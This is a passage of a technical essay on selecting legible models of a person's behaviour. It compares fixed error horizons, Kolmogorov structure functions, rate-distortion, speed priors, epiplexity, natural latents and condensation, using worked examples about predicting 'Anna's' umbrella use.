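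A single horizon also may not suit every part of a model. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) repeats the skew-normal experiment with two groups that depart from a bell curve by different amounts. Coarsening works well when the departures are equal, but here it still splits the more lopsided group into several. If Anna's preferences are simple but her beliefs about the weather are not, a horizon that suits one part of the model may be wrong for the other.

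The horizon also depends on what counts as an observation. If the designer replaces one record per morning with a video of 10,000 frames, a horizon of a million observations covers only 100 mornings. Each morning's video also contains much more detail that a simulator could predict better than the legible model. The designer would have to reconsider T whenever the data format changed.

### What a fixed horizon gives up

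Under the usual rule, a better hypothesis eventually wins however long it is. Under the fixed-horizon rule, suppose M is the selected model and S is any other hypothesis. Since M has the lower score, L(M) + T·e(M) ≤ L(S) + T·e(S), and therefore

e(M) − e(S) ≤ (L(S) − L(M)) / T.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe and T is 10^6, the selected model loses at most 0.001 bits more per observation than the true process would. The predictor therefore does fairly well when the true process is simple. But the gap may not close as data accumulate, so the total excess loss may grow indefinitely. If the true process takes 10^9 bits, the bound is about 1,000 bits per observation, which is useless because predicting even odds every time loses only one bit per observation. The predictor is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable pattern eventually, which is the property that made Solomonoff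 induction attractive.

The posterior also remains permanently uncertain about the parameters of the models it keeps. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, T is 100, and 70% of tosses are heads. After unlimited data, the posterior for the bias is the one an ordinary Bayesian would have after 70 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Ray and colleagues' 2026 paper proves a general version of this for a standard class of models. When the power shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the posterior keeps the mathematical form of the prior instead of narrowing to a point.

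Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate if the data are corrupted, because no amount of such data can remove all doubt about the truth. They also call it the method's main disadvantage, since the posterior will be too vague if the corruption is smaller than expected. The method gets support from Jewson's point that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally not the effect of misspecification. A designer who keeps adding data to a wrong model may therefore gain little by counting the new data in full.

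The effect of choosing a particular universal machine also becomes permanent. Suppose a hypothesis is 2,000 bits longer on one machine than on another. Under the usual rule, any steady advantage in prediction eventually outweighs the extra 2,000 bits. With T = 10^6, an advantage of less than 0.002 bits per observation never does. Two designers with different machines could see the same unlimited data and select different models forever, even though one of the models predicts better.

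This permanence is partly an advantage for a designer who wants legible parts. On the machine with a 1,000-bit escape code, a legible model of Anna takes 41 bits, and a 30-bit correction written as an ordinary program would take 1,030. If the correction saves one bit a week, it can improve the score only if T exceeds 7,210 mornings. A horizon of 5,000 would permanently exclude the correction but still allow the legible model. The new trade-off works here by giving the constraints a lasting effect, although Steiner wrote that the solution was a different trade-off and not better constraints.

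A bad choice of machine would last just as long, because under the fixed-horizon rule the data can correct the choice only when it makes predictions sufficiently worse. The escape code also does nothing to prevent distortions within the legible parts. For example, if the "world model" takes the date as an input, its ordinary settings can store the Tuesday habit as a higher chance of rain on Tuesdays.

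### Short models that are still misleading

The fixed-horizon rule limits the length of a model, but a short program can be as unreadable as a long one. In the mixture experiment, using fewer groups made the model easier to interpret because each group already had a clear meaning, but a general search over programs does not guarantee that the parts of a program will have clear meanings.

Giving length more weight can even preserve a wrong label. Suppose storing Anna's habit as a higher "chance of rain" on Tuesdays takes 20 bits, and stating it as a separate rule takes 30. Suppose the model also predicts whether she hangs her laundry outside, and the distorted belief about rain makes those predictions worse by 0.02 bit per morning. Under the usual scoring, the separate rule makes up for its ten extra bits after 500 mornings, and the label becomes accurate again. With a fixed horizon of 400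 mornings, the extra error adds only 8 bits, so the distorted version keeps the better score however much data arrives.

The same thing could happen at a much larger scale in the quantum chemistry example, where the intended initial state describes the molecules of the whole Earth and the unintended one describes a computer. Suppose describing the intended state takes 10^12 bits, describing the computer takes 10^9, and the computer's coarser simulation loses one extra bit per observation. The usual rule would switch to the intended state after about 10^12 observations, but with any shorter horizon, the fixed-horizon rule would never switch. If the two were equally accurate, both rules would select the computer.

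These figures assume that the intended state has to specify every molecule precisely. Minimum message length could shorten the description, because it uses few bits on parameters that hardly affect the data, such as the positions of molecules deep underground. But the molecules that affect observations would still need precise descriptions, which might take more bits than describing the computer.

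## Separating structure from detail, and charging for computation

The fixed-horizon rule limits a model's length indirectly, by limiting how much its accuracy can count. A designer could also cap the length directly or penalize long running times. Either method can exclude a simulator of Anna, but they exclude different kinds of simulator.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed describing data by the best model available at each level of complexity. He left only a short abstract on the idea, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

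A model here is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. An example is the set of all sequences of 10,000 coin tosses with exactly 2,000 ones. To describe x with the model's help, we first describe the set and then give x's position in a list of its members, which takes log₂|S| bits. If K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists S and halts, the structure function is

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

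Using sets instead of probability distributions makes little difference. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that h_x(α) is also the lowest total log loss on x that any prediction method of at most α bits can achieve, up to terms logarithmic in the length of x. The curve therefore plots the model's error against its length, which is the trade-off behind the two-part code.

The curve never rises, because a higher cap only adds candidates. It also can't fall below the line K(x) − α, because a description of S followed by x's position in S is a program for x. One more bit of model can always remove about one bit of error, by halving S and stating which half contains x, so once the curve reaches the line, it stays close to it. The simplest model at that point is the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures all the regularity in the data, and more complex models only move noise from the second part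 of the code to the first.

Suppose a biased coin gives 2,000 ones in 10,000 tosses, with no other pattern. The table treats the number of tosses as known and leaves out the few bits needed to specify how to read each description.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of tosses | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exactly 2,000 ones | 14 | 7,213 | 7,227 |
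| Exactly 2,000 ones, and 1,000 bits about which sequence | 1,014 | 6,213 | 7,227 |
| This exact sequence | 7,227 | 0 | 7,227 |

The first 14 bits remove 2,787 bits of error, and each later bit removes only one. The last three models have the same total, and the simplest of them, the second model, is the minimal sufficient statistic.

This method removes only the details that nobody could have predicted. After 10^12 observations, the simulator of Anna has encoded the data in 10^10 fewer bits than the legible model, and its description is only 10^9 bits longer. The legible model is then not a sufficient statistic, because the simulator's extra bits describe real regularities in her behaviour. To exclude the simulator, the designer has to cap model complexity below that of the minimal sufficient statistic and accept a model that misses some structure.

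### The best fit under a cap

Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem concerns what a cap like this does to the fit. They measure fit by the randomness deficiency,

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. For a typical member of S, no description is much shorter than its position in the list, so the deficiency is close to zero. A run of 10,000 zeros belongs to the set of all sequences of 10,000 tosses, but a tiny program prints it, so its deficiency is nearly 10,000 bits.

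The theorem states that the smallest deficiency available under a cap of α is

h_x(α) + α − K(x),

again give or take logarithmic terms. The set that gives the shortest two-part code under the cap also achieves this smallest deficiency. In the coin example, a cap of zero leaves a deficiency of 10,000 + 0 − 7,227 = 2,773 bits.

This guarantee holds for every string, even if the cap excludes the true source. Statistical guarantees usually hold only with high probability, and many assume that the true source is among the candidates. Suppose the best million-bit model of Anna loses 0.01 bit more per observation than the simulator. After 10^12 observations, the model's deficiency is about nine billion bits, but no other model under the cap fits substantially better.

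The second part of the code has to measure how well the model itself predicts. If we used K(x|S) there instead of log₂|S|, a fair-coin model would score about as well on a run of zeros as a model of a coin that always gives zero, because in both cases a short program could print the zeros without using the model.

The best-fitting model may not be legible. Suppose the designer sets the cap at 10^4 bits, just enough for the legible model, and that model uses 30 bits on a preference that affects one morning a year. A program that stores the Tuesday habit instead of this preference has the same length and predicts better. With enough data, the rule will select a program with every such replacement, because under a cap the designer's parts take up space that could hold something that improves prediction more.

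### Equally good models with nothing in common

Very different models can also have the same score. In one of Vereshchagin and Vitányi's examples, x is a string of random bits. One model is the set of strings with the same first half as x, and another is the set with the same second half. If x has 10,000 bits, each model takes about 5,000 bits to describe, and identifying x within the set takes about 5,000 more. The two models therefore have equal scores, although they contain no information in common.

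In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) look for a way to tell natural models from unnatural ones. If a string consists of a fixed beginning followed by random bits, the natural model is the set of all strings with that beginning. Running every program up to some length and grouping the resulting strings by when they appear can produce a set with the same complexity and size as the natural model, even though its members have nothing recognisable in common.

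One proposal is to require a short program that finds the model from the data and also gives an answer for every other string. Roughly, the model must be one class in a simple classification of all strings. "Strings with this beginning" passes the test, because we can sort any string by its beginning. For some data, every set of the second kind with about the same size and complexity as the natural model fails the test. For other data, at some levels of complexity, every model that passes fits much worse than the best model available.

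The test comes closer to capturing naturalness than a score based only on length and error, but it still doesn't require a class to mean anything to people. For example, sorting mornings by the remainder after dividing the date by 11 is also a simple classification.

### Choosing which errors matter

Log loss counts every predictable detail. Rate-distortion theory, which studies compression that loses information, lets the user count errors differently. Engineers who compress music, for example, can give little weight to errors at frequencies that nobody hears. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, apply the idea to single strings. The user chooses a distortion measure d(x, y), which says how badly y represents x, and a tolerance δ. The result is the complexity of the simplest acceptable substitute:

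r_x(δ) = min { K(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ }.

The structure function is the special case in which y is a set S and the distortion is log₂|S|. Under mild conditions, the earlier theorem extends to other distortion measures, so among descriptions of a given complexity, the one with the least distortion is also close to the best fit.

One experiment added random errors to a simple black-and-white picture of a cross and used an ordinary compression algorithm to estimate complexity. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best approximation differed from the clean cross in only three places. Distortion fell quickly up to that point and much more slowly after it, so someone who had never seen the clean cross could have found the right level of detail from the curve of distortion against bits.

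The cross is an easy case because its noise is random. Anna's Tuesday umbrella is not random, so the designer would have to decide that it doesn't matter. If the designer counts only errors in how often she takes the umbrella in each kind of weather, a correction for Tuesdays doesn't improve a model that already gets these averages right. But if she takes the umbrella on 5% of other sunny days and on every Tuesday, her average for sunny days is about 19%. The fitted "preferences" would then understate how much she minds the umbrella. The designer could avoid this by leaving Tuesdays out of the averages, but would need to know about the habit first.

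### What no program can compute

No program can compute the structure function. As with the Solomonoff prior, a program can keep improving its estimate, but nobody can tell how close the estimate is. The smallest randomness deficiency available under a cap on model complexity is even harder to estimate, because no program can approach it steadily from above or below. The two-part code is therefore more practical to work with, since a shorter code always gives a better guarantee of fit. Even someone who knew K(x) would have no general method for finding the minimal sufficient statistic.

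The curve is also hard to guess, because Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that it can take almost any shape within the limits described above. A model slightly over the cap may therefore fit far better than anything under it. For some strings, the minimal sufficient statistic is nearly as complex as the string itself. Levin told them he did not believe such strings could exist in the world.

Real compressors always produce an estimate of complexity, but its error can be large, and nobody can know how large. Vereshchagin and Shen likewise see a big gap between this theory and machine learning, which often works without a theoretical explanation.

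A cap on length also doesn't exclude short programs that take a very long time to run. If the laws of physics and a suitable starting state have a short description, a simulation of every atom in Anna's body could fit under the cap. Excluding it would require a limit on computation.

### Charging for running time

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. If a program p has ℓ(p) bits and takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then

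Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)].

Doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar idea to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to the Solomonoff prior. His method runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Strings that appear only in late phases have low probability.

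*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that Schmidhuber's prior effectively gives a program of length ℓ and running time t a weight of 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor. It therefore penalises length twice as heavily as the Solomonoff prior. The paper proposes a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, which matches Levin's measure more directly.

Suppose that a 10-bit program takes 2^30 steps to print some data, and a 25-bit program takes 2^10. The Solomonoff prior favours the shorter program by a factor of 2^15. The variant favours the faster one by 2^5, because its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 35 bits instead of 40. Schmidhuber's prior favours the shorter program by 2^10.

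A logarithmic charge for computation barely affects the billion-bit simulator of Anna. If the simulator takes 10^30 steps and a legible model takes 10^6, their charges are about 100 bits and 20 bits. The 80-bit difference delays the crossover by 8,000 observations, compared with a total wait of 10^11. If both running times grow in proportion to the number of observations, the difference stays at 80 bits.

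A charge for every step would have a much larger effect, because the total charge would grow with the data. Suppose the simulator takes 10^15 steps for each morning. At one bit per 10^16 steps, the charge would be 0.1 bit per morning, more than the 0.01 bit the simulator saves, so it would never overtake the legible model. At one bit per 10^18 steps, the charge would be only 0.001 bit per morning, and the simulator would eventually overtake the legible model. The designer would have to choose this rate, as with the fixed error horizon.

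Running time can also distinguish the intended initial state in the quantum chemistry example from one that contains a computer, because a computer made of simulated molecules runs far more slowly than the machine simulating it. But if each of its operations took a billion steps on the outer machine, a logarithmic penalty on running time would add only about 30 bits, so a strict limit on running time would be much more effective.

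### How well speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant learns well if the process behind the data is fast enough. Some program must be able to estimate the process's probabilities, to within a constant factor, in a time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the data. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the process, counted for example as the number of wrong guesses. The extra loss of the speed-prior predictor is then at most

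2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n after n observations. If L is 1,000 and D is 10, for example, the extra loss is at most 220 wrong guesses. For a deterministic process, the total number of errors grows only logarithmically.

The average extra loss per observation goes to zero. If a fast enough process generates Anna's choices, the predictor eventually does about as well as a simulator of that process, and a legible model that keeps losing 0.01 bit per morning can't keep dominating the predictions. This kind of time penalty changes which processes the guarantee covers, but data can still shift weight away from a model with legible labels.

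Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's original prior only on deterministic sequences. Both speed priors are computable, with an upper bound on computing time that is exponential for the original and doubly exponential for the variant. Neither is computable in polynomial time, for much the same reason that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

### Slow physics

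One participant in an online discussion objected to any time penalty in a prior over laws of nature, because simulation time did not seem relevant to him when judging fundamental hypotheses. He would consider quantum mechanics likely even if simulating it took more than polynomial time. Another participant thought that a reasonable time penalty would leave most of the results about Solomonoff induction intact.

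If the time needed for an exact simulation of a quantum system doubles with each extra particle, simulating Anna's roughly 10^28 atoms would add about 10^28 bits under a logarithmic charge. An advantage of 0.01 bit per morning would take 10^30 mornings to make up for that. If the time doubled with each new observation instead, the charge would grow by one bit per observation, and even perfect predictions would score no better than guessing at even odds.

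The objection is strong if the weights are supposed to express which laws are true, since nature need not be easy for us to calculate. It matters less to a designer who only wants a usable model of Anna, because an exact simulation of her atoms is useless if nobody can run it. But excluding that simulation still allows coarser ones, such as a large neural network that imitates her, which could run quickly and still be opaque.

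### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a strict time limit in place of a charge. They consider every program P that can generate data and calculate probabilities within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

ℓ(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the program's length plus its expected total log loss on the data X. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such an observer.

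Entropy and epiplexity both depend on the observer's time limit. A secure random number generator can turn a 256-bit key into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time would find the key and explain all the data with a short program, but for an observer with limited time, the data have almost a million bits of entropy and very little epiplexity.

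Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method adds up how far the network's loss is above its final value throughout training. This sum is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide its training. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives lower estimates, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

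The first experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. One rule produced regular patterns with little apparent randomness or epiplexity. Another produced apparent randomness but almost no epiplexity, and a third, rule 54, produced substantial amounts of both.

In a second experiment, networks learned from chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but gave it higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that version were as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the other, and much better at judging who was ahead. In another comparison, English text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. The images ranked lowest because more than 99% of their information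 was random.

### When simulation becomes affordable

Another experiment with rule 54, which is directly relevant to Steiner's argument, compared two networks. The first had to predict a later state directly, while the second could work through the intermediate steps and so simulate the automaton exactly. With little computing power, the first network did better. Finzi and colleagues explain that it had to learn large-scale patterns, such as groups of cells that move together and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the second network suddenly became the better model, and its estimated description length dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues conclude that it had probably learned to simulate the simple rule step by step.

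This supports Steiner's expectation that ample computing power favours low-level simulation. But the simulator was shorter than the model it replaced, so a limit on length would also have favoured it. Only the limit on computation kept the large-scale patterns in use. The automaton's rule is also much easier to read than a long list of patterns and collisions, whereas simulations are usually opaque.

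Finzi and colleagues consider this case uncommon. With natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, at least until someone can simulate the physics behind the data, which they think probably requires more computation than any physical observer could perform. Their estimates suggest that when computing power isn't the constraint, epiplexity grows as a power of the amount of data. If the exponent were 0.7, ten times as much data would make the best model about five times as long.

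A short process can also require a much longer predictor. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work out who it is from clues. In a simplified version of this problem, networks learned to predict sequences generated from a table of probabilities, part of which was hidden from them. They used the visible part and inferred the rest from the sequence, although generating the data required no inference. A fast model of Anna might similarly need many shortcuts for guessing whether she slept badly or is late for work. These shortcuts wouldn't simulate her brain, and people might not have words for them.

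### What each rule holds fixed

The table compares these rules on the running examples.

| Rule | What stays fixed | Billion-bit simulator | 30-bit Tuesday correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error horizon | Observations over which error counts | Out if the horizon is below about 10^11 | In at any horizon that admits the legible model |
| Cap on complexity | Bits in the model | Out if the cap is below 10^9 bits | In if it predicts better than what it displaces |
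| Rate-distortion | Tolerated error | Out if a shorter model meets the tolerance | Out if the uncorrected model meets the tolerance |
| Logarithmic time charge | Price of doubling the running time | In after a slightly longer wait | In |
| Strict time limit | Running time | Out if it runs too slowly | In |

All of these rules can make a model coarser, but none of them specifically favors parts that people understand. Suppose a program stores one number for Anna's belief about rain and another for her dislike of getting wet. A second program stores their sum and difference, and recovers the original numbers with a little arithmetic when needed. The two programs make the same predictions and have almost the same length and running time. The rules might slightly favor the first program, but they could favor the second if the sum and difference were quicker to calculate from the data. Finzi and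 colleagues make a similar point about epiplexity, which measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content".

Rate-distortion gives the designer the most control, because a distortion measure can include a judgement about what matters. But it can protect "preferences" only if the designer can already say what counts as an error in them. A penalty on epiplexity would not help the designer define those errors. It would also be hard to apply during training because, according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), existing ways of estimating epiplexity do not naturally provide a signal that takes little enough compute to guide each training step.

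A limit on computation has one advantage over the other rules, which is that people work under such a limit too. Someone watching the Game of Life soon picks out the small patterns that travel across the grid, called gliders, because following every cell takes too long. Limited computing power similarly favors a network that represents gliders, but it doesn't favor one that represents Anna's wish to stay dry if some other quantity predicts her umbrella use just as quickly.

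## Finding legible concepts after the model is learned

A designer can also let the model learn without imposing a structure on it, so that it becomes as accurate as the data and computing power allow. The designer then searches the learned model for things that people have words for, such as rain or Anna's wish to stay dry, and labels them.

### What an interface has to respect

In the 2021 thread, Steiner and Wentworth disagreed about how to choose such a translation. Wentworth held that people have to narrow down a model in some legible way if they want more from it than probabilities of low-level states. Steiner expected them to choose an interface based directly on what they needed it for, such as comparing two models' ratings of the same possible future. Wentworth replied that an interface can meet its users' needs without fitting the system, and its output will then mislead them.

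Wentworth's example was a model that can output only one best estimate and a margin of error. Suppose Anna gets home at about 5:30 on half her workdays and at about 8:30 on the others. The average is 7:00, when she almost never arrives, and a margin wide enough to cover both times doesn't show that she has two usual arrival times.

Steiner replied with the argument about legible parts. In one respect this argument supports Wentworth's view, because labels such as "preferences" are also an interface chosen for convenience.

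Another reason to consider this approach is that a length penalty may not exclude the simulator's predictions. In a separate online discussion, one participant suggested penalising complexity more steeply than Solomonoff induction does. Another pointed out that a short hypothesis can itself be a universal mixture with the ordinary penalty. Suppose the program for such a mixture takes 10^4 bits. By the dominance bound, its total loss exceeds the billion-bit simulator's by at most about 10^9 bits, which is 10^−11 bit per observation after 10^20 observations. With a fixed horizon of a million observations, the mixture scores about 10,000 bits and the legible model scores 20,000, so the rule that rejects the simulator still selects a program that learns to predict like it.

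The first participant hoped to close this loophole by requiring hypotheses to process each observation separately, so that they could not learn from earlier ones. A strict time limit would also exclude the mixture, though a learning program that runs faster might replace it.

### What many hypotheses have in common

A commenter on the quantum chemistry thought experiment proposes finding concepts without restricting the hypotheses, by looking for information that recurs across many likely programs that fit the data. A concept like "strawberry" can't depend on the details of one program if it is to remain usable when the physical theory changes. A hypothesis based on atoms and one based on quantum fields have very different internal states, but someone who could decode both would find a strawberry on the same plate.

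The commenter admits that this only narrows the search. Hypotheses that fit the data all reproduce the webcam's picture of the strawberry, so the picture recurs across them as reliably as the strawberry itself. The programs must also differ in relevant ways, because a million versions of one program that differ only in unused code would match in everything else, including their mistakes.

### Natural latents

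Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, develop a precise theory of when one model's concepts translate into another's. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain data but that isn't itself in the data. Take two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
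- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the particles in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests that "dog" works similarly, summarizing what is relevant to many dogs without the details of any particular one.

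Now suppose a second model makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains them with a different latent, Γ, which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Γ determines Λ. By redundancy, we can compute Λ from X₁ or from X₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ, so the two computed values are too. Since those values are always equal, they can be independent only if Λ has a single possible value given Γ.

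Conversely, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate into every model of this kind. The second model could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ always satisfies mediation, or it could use X₂. A latent that translates into both of these models must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases are approximate. Let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Γ, and let ε_red be the most bits needed, on average, to state Λ for someone who has seen only one of the two parts. Then

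H(Λ | Γ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the average number of bits needed to state Λ for someone who knows Γ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact algebraic proof.

### A coin flipped in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let Γ be the bias and Λ the side that came up more often in the first batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The second batch is usually enough to infer Λ, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly because of nearly fair coins. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 more bits to specify Λ, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

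The winning side, however, is not a natural latent, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The bias accounts for all of the shared information, but it is not exactly natural either, because neither batch reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell still expect the bias of a die to be approximately natural between the first 500 and the last 500 rolls, because each half gives nearly the same estimate, whereas a single roll would reveal very little. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* recommends the same grouping and notes that redundancy across two or three large groups is enough to match the latents of two agents.

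A looser form of redundancy requires only that the second batch add little information about the latent once we have seen the first. For the coin's bias, the second batch adds about half a bit, however long the two equal batches are. A computer-checked proof from 2026 shows that whenever a latent approximately meets the looser conditions, some function of the data meets the strict ones, with a total error at most a constant times larger. It replaces an earlier proof that contained an invalid step.

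The constant was 1,771 at first and was later reduced to 96. Under the looser conditions, the total error for the coin's bias is about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a strict latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. This bound is not useful here, because a latent that records nothing has a total error of only 3.9 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the best possible constant is closer to 2.

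### Condensation

A natural latent is a single quantity, whereas people use many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an imaginary information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, tags each notebook with the questions it helps to answer, and fetches every notebook that has a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

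Suppose the answers to questions A and B take 1,000 bits each and have 400 bits in common. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch.

| Arrangement | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed notebook | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| One notebook for each question | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A shared notebook and two specific ones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Only the third arrangement is as short as possible in every column. In Demski's example, a notebook on differential equations is used for questions about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) applies the idea to a few words of text, where the concept "the topic is animals" covers several words and "word 2 is dog" covers one. The concepts that cover a word must together be enough to reconstruct it.

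Eisenstat proves that if two people each arrange the same answers almost as efficiently as possible, their systems of notebooks approximately correspond. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case in which all the shared information is in one notebook.

The rules in the previous sections score a model by its length, error or running time. Demski points out that the shortest program for some data may be an incomprehensible mess, like the single compressed notebook. Condensation addresses this weakness by rewarding the division of information into reusable parts, without losing accuracy.

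An efficient division doesn't always exist. Suppose A and B are fair coin tosses and C records whether they match. Any two determine the third, so together the three contain only two bits. But no two share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook, and recording each in its own notebook takes three bits.

Demski also criticises the theory for ignoring how much computation is needed and for assuming that visitors ask several questions at once. The second assumption matters because, as the table shows, if each visitor asked only one question, a separate notebook for each question would work as well as the shared arrangement, and there would be no reason to favour common concepts.

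*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a more tolerant version. It limits the number of latents, requires each to be recoverable from a large enough share of the observations it affects, and requires latents to be approximately independent given the broader concepts they share. In the working example, several dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. With enough observations, the biases are the latents. If the latents also affect clearly different sets of observations, two people's latents should match one to one. Otherwise, each of one person's latents is determined by a small set of the other person's.

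Eisenstat considers this example somewhat artificial, and more natural ones cause problems. In a picture of a tree, we should be able to recover the tree's overall position without the part that shows a particular branch. Otherwise, the two concepts become entangled. This works well only if the tree is much larger than the branch.

A random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step, poses a different problem. Given its value at any moment, its past and future are independent, so one can describe the walk by its values at chosen moments. But two people may choose different moments. A few of one person's values then nearly determine each of the other's, though the two sets of values don't match one-to-one. If Anna's mood drifts like this, two friends could divide her year into different periods and both describe it well.

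### Whether the universal machine still matters

Natural latents depend on the probabilities of observations, not on the lengths of programs. So if two Solomonoff predictors with different universal machines make the same predictions, they have the same natural latents between X₁ and X₂, even if they give the most weight to different programs. For the same reason, natural latents can't be used to choose between two programs that make the same predictions, even if one attributes Anna's Tuesday umbrella to a belief about rain and the other attributes it to her colleague.

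The choice of machine still matters before the predictions converge. After ten zeros, the natural and gruesome machines from the earlier example predict different next symbols, so what two parts of the data have in common can also depend on which machine is used.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* examines how two Solomonoff inductors could agree on a category. For example, a customer in a foreign bar points to someone else's unfamiliar drink, asks for one of those, and gets the expected kind. The algorithmic version of natural latents explains such agreement using Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy, so the choice of universal machine affects what counts as shared information, but only up to a constant.

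This constant can be large. Two unrelated random strings of a million bits share almost no information on an ordinary machine. But if another machine has a built-in list of the positions where they differ, a short program can produce either string from the other. On that machine they share about a million bits, and each string is a natural latent of the pair. Condensation depends on the machine in a similar way, since a notebook tagged with every question may have to include instructions for reading all the others.

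### From a theorem to a learned model

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the two models to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the data. People predict Anna less well than the simulator does, so the theorem can't apply to everything about her. But it allows the models to disagree elsewhere, so a designer can look for coarse observations that both predict equally well.

The concept found depends on how the data is divided. If X₁ and X₂ are Anna's umbrella records for two different years, they share both her Tuesday habit and her dislike of getting wet, so the natural latent has to include both. If X₁ is her umbrella use on days other than Tuesday and X₂ is whether she hangs her laundry outside, the latent doesn't include the habit. The designer's choice of observations therefore determines some of what the labels were supposed to determine.

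Whether a gas's average energy is a natural latent also depends on how far apart the two times are. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats it as one between distant times, because chaos wipes out almost all other information about the gas's earlier state. A critic objected that over short intervals, the particles' positions and velocities largely determine what happens next, and knowing the energy hardly helps predict it.

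Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the translation may be hard to find. The simulator's latent determines the natural one, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated it is to calculate one from the other. For example, the theorem would still hold if the simulator stored its state in encrypted form.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers how to look for a concept inside a learned model. In its example, scientists see the Game of Life only through two sensors. They notice a pattern of readings more often than they would expect by chance and suspect that something they call a "glider" causes it, but they don't know that a glider consists of five live cells. They train a model that turns random bits into realistic sensor readings. Since the model produces the pattern as often as the real sensors do, they expect some structure inside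 it to correspond to gliders, and they can look for whatever explains that frequency. The method starts from an effect of the concept, so nobody has to define the concept in terms of the model's parts.

Wentworth and Lorell think that different learners often converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out likely meanings, and researchers find apparent human concepts in neural networks. A critic attributes the agreement between current AI systems to their training on human photographs, text and code. A model trained on Anna's daily records might therefore share many of people's concepts, but the agreement between current systems is weaker evidence about a simulator that works at the level of atoms.

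### When a concept has no counterpart

Some familiar concepts fail the conditions even in simple cases. Suppose Anna predicts rain on half of all mornings and takes her umbrella on half of them, and her prediction matches her choice 90% of the time. The prediction and the choice share about 0.53 bits of information per morning. A latent that records nothing leaves all of this shared information unexplained. A latent that records her prediction satisfies mediation, but someone who sees only whether she took the umbrella still lacks about 0.47 bits of it. A single morning therefore doesn't provide a natural latent that represents her belief about rain, though the belief may be real. Many mornings could reveal her general tendencies, but those are a different concept from her belief on a particular morning.

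Preferences are a deeper problem. Redundancy requires each part of the data to determine the latent, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't determine a reward function. Anna's reward function, separated from her planner, therefore can't be a natural latent of her choices. The natural latent would be closer to her policy, which includes her mistakes.

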